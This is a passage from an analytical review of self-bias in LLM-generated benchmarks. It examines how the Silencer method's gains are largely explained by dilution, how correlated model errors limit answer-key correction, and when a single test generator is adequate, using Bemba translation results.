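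Combining the benchmarks reduced self-bias by far the most. In mathematics, it fell from 0.1002 to 0.0218, but such a drop can happen without the questions becoming fairer. Suppose a model scores 7 points too high on its own questions and has no advantage on anyone else's. If it wrote one seventh of a combined test, its total score is only 1 point too high, even though it still scores 7 points too high on its own questions.

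This dilution can account for almost the whole drop. The number of generators varied from three to seven. If each number came up equally often, a model wrote on average

(1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7) ÷ 5 = 0.219

of the combined test. Multiplying 0.1002 by 0.219 gives an expected self-bias of 0.0219, almost exactly the measured value. The same calculation gives 0.0113 for language understanding and 0.0204 for commonsense reasoning. The measured values are slightly lower, which could happen if models did a little worse on their rivals' questions than on human-written ones.

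Dilution also explains most of the benefit of adding generators. The next table appears to cover mathematics. Its second column shows 0.1002 divided by the number of generators.

| Generators | Expected from dilution | Equal weights | Silencer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| 7 | 0.014 | 0.008 | 0.005 |

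The equal-weight figures average 0.017 rather than the 0.022 in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Even with the lower figure, dilution would account for about 94 percent of the drop in mathematics.

Silencer's weights make almost no difference with three generators, the number in the Bemba study, and help more with larger groups. Writing more questions doesn't reduce self-bias. When Yuan and colleagues increased the benchmarks from 50 to 200 questions per subtask, self-bias with equal weights stayed at 0.021.

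Dilution is still useful to someone choosing a model. If every candidate writes an equal share of the test and has the same advantage on its own questions, the advantages cancel out in the ranking. But a candidate that wrote none of the questions would look worse than it is. In the example with seven authors, an equally good eighth model would score 1 point lower than the others.

Combined benchmarks also agreed better with human-written ones. The correlation between the reference models' scores on the two kinds of test rose from 0.655 to 0.833, averaged over the three tasks and both baselines. For BenchMaker in mathematics, the correlation rose from 0.786 to 0.837 with the first three steps, to 0.922 after combining the benchmarks, and to 0.939 with the weights. Some of this gain is probably unrelated to self-bias, since combining tests also averages out other peculiarities of each generator.

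Silencer uses about 30 percent more tokens, which Yuan and colleagues consider acceptable because benchmarks are usually small. They don't report results for the simplest alternative, combining the original benchmarks without rewording the questions or rechecking the answers. By the dilution formula, this would give a self-bias of about 0.026 in mathematics, compared with 0.022 when the questions go through all three steps. A user who mainly wants to reduce self-bias could therefore get most of the benefit just by mixing questions from several models.

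### Shared mistakes and shared habits

Other models can correct an answer key only if they don't make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

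The similarity can be greater in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the models that were right were often outvoted.

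In Silencer, the model that wrote an item weighs the other models' reasoning instead of taking a vote. Even so, the share of correct answers in the key rose only from 87.7 to 89.2 percent, as judged by OpenAI's o3-mini. A mistake that all the generators share gives none of them an advantage over the others, but it penalises any model that answers correctly, which is a problem when a new model is better than the ones that wrote the test.

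Rewording has limits too, because it seems to leave much of what is distinctive about a model's writing. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which model had written a text, and it was still more than 90 percent accurate after another model had rephrased the texts. This suggests that a model's habits include content as well as wording, though a recognisable text isn't necessarily easier for the model that wrote it.

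The rewriter may also add its own style, a risk that Xu and colleagues mention when they suggest paraphrasing as future work. If GPT-4.1 reworded every passage in the Bemba tests, some of the advantage could move from the original authors to GPT-4.1. Choosing a rewriter at random, as Silencer does, spreads that advantage over all the models. Every rewriter would also write Bemba poorly and could introduce new errors.

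Adding generators may not add much variety if they write alike. Jiang and colleagues warn of this because they found similar responses across model families. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute how strong the similarity is, but their data show that variety can depend on a few models. In their experiment with metaphors about time, 26 of the 37 distinct comparisons appeared only in responses that listed several metaphors, and most of those responses came from five of the 15 models. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so better instructions may help more than another similar generator.

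Silencer's three tasks all have answers that a program can check against a key. A translation test without reference translations has no key, so the third step doesn't apply. The nearest equivalent would be to have several models score each translation, which would dilute each model's preference for its own work.

Combining tests from three models would leave a third of each model's advantage on its own test. Claude's self-bias of −0.617 on its own Bemba test would still improve its combined rank by about 0.2 places. Averaged over the three Bemba tests, GPT-4.1 ranks 1.31, Gemini 1.41 and Claude 1.58. The remaining advantages are therefore large enough to change the order if they don't cancel out.

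### When one generator is enough

Xu and colleagues consider a single generator adequate when the test is in a language the models write well or when the models under test differ greatly in quality.

The chat experiment supports the first condition for two of the three models. Gemini's self-bias was −0.018 in English and 0.068 in Korean, compared with −0.385 in Bemba. Claude's was 0.005, −0.038 and −0.180 in the same languages. However, GPT-4.1 favoured itself by about 0.2 places in all three, so using a strong language does not guarantee low self-bias. For translation, almost every score in a strong language may also be close to the maximum, as in the Chinese test, which leaves little basis for a ranking.

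The evidence for the second condition comes from the Bemba tests of three open models. The table gives their average ranks.

| Model under test | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 1.125 | 1.110 | 1.160 |
| Mistral-Large-2411 | 1.675 | 1.623 | 1.630 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.335 | 2.558 | 2.285 |

The order is the same on every test, and neighbouring models are at least 0.47 places apart. The largest disagreement concerns Qwen3-32B, which ranks about 0.25 places worse on GPT-4.1's test than on the other two. (Xu and colleagues call this a bias "toward" Qwen3-32B, but higher ranks are worse, so GPT-4.1's test puts it at a disadvantage.)

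None of the open models wrote or scored these tests, so none could benefit from self-bias. The results therefore show that an outside generator can rank clearly different models, but not that a candidate can safely write its own test when the gap in quality is large. The gap would at least have to exceed the likely self-bias, which reached about 0.6 places in Bemba.

When a model being evaluated must also generate the test items, researchers can restrict what it writes. *SOMA*, the benchmark on first-person video, had Gemini 2.5 Flash fill in fixed templates, and removed any question that Gemini and at least one of three other models could answer without seeing the video. This filter removes some questions that Gemini could answer from the wording alone, but Gemini could still have an advantage on the rest.

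Using a generator that isn't being tested avoids the problem more directly, but it should preferably come from a company with no model in the comparison, especially if it also scores the answers. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, the scores were too high for models weaker than the one that supplied the answers, particularly those from the same company as that model.
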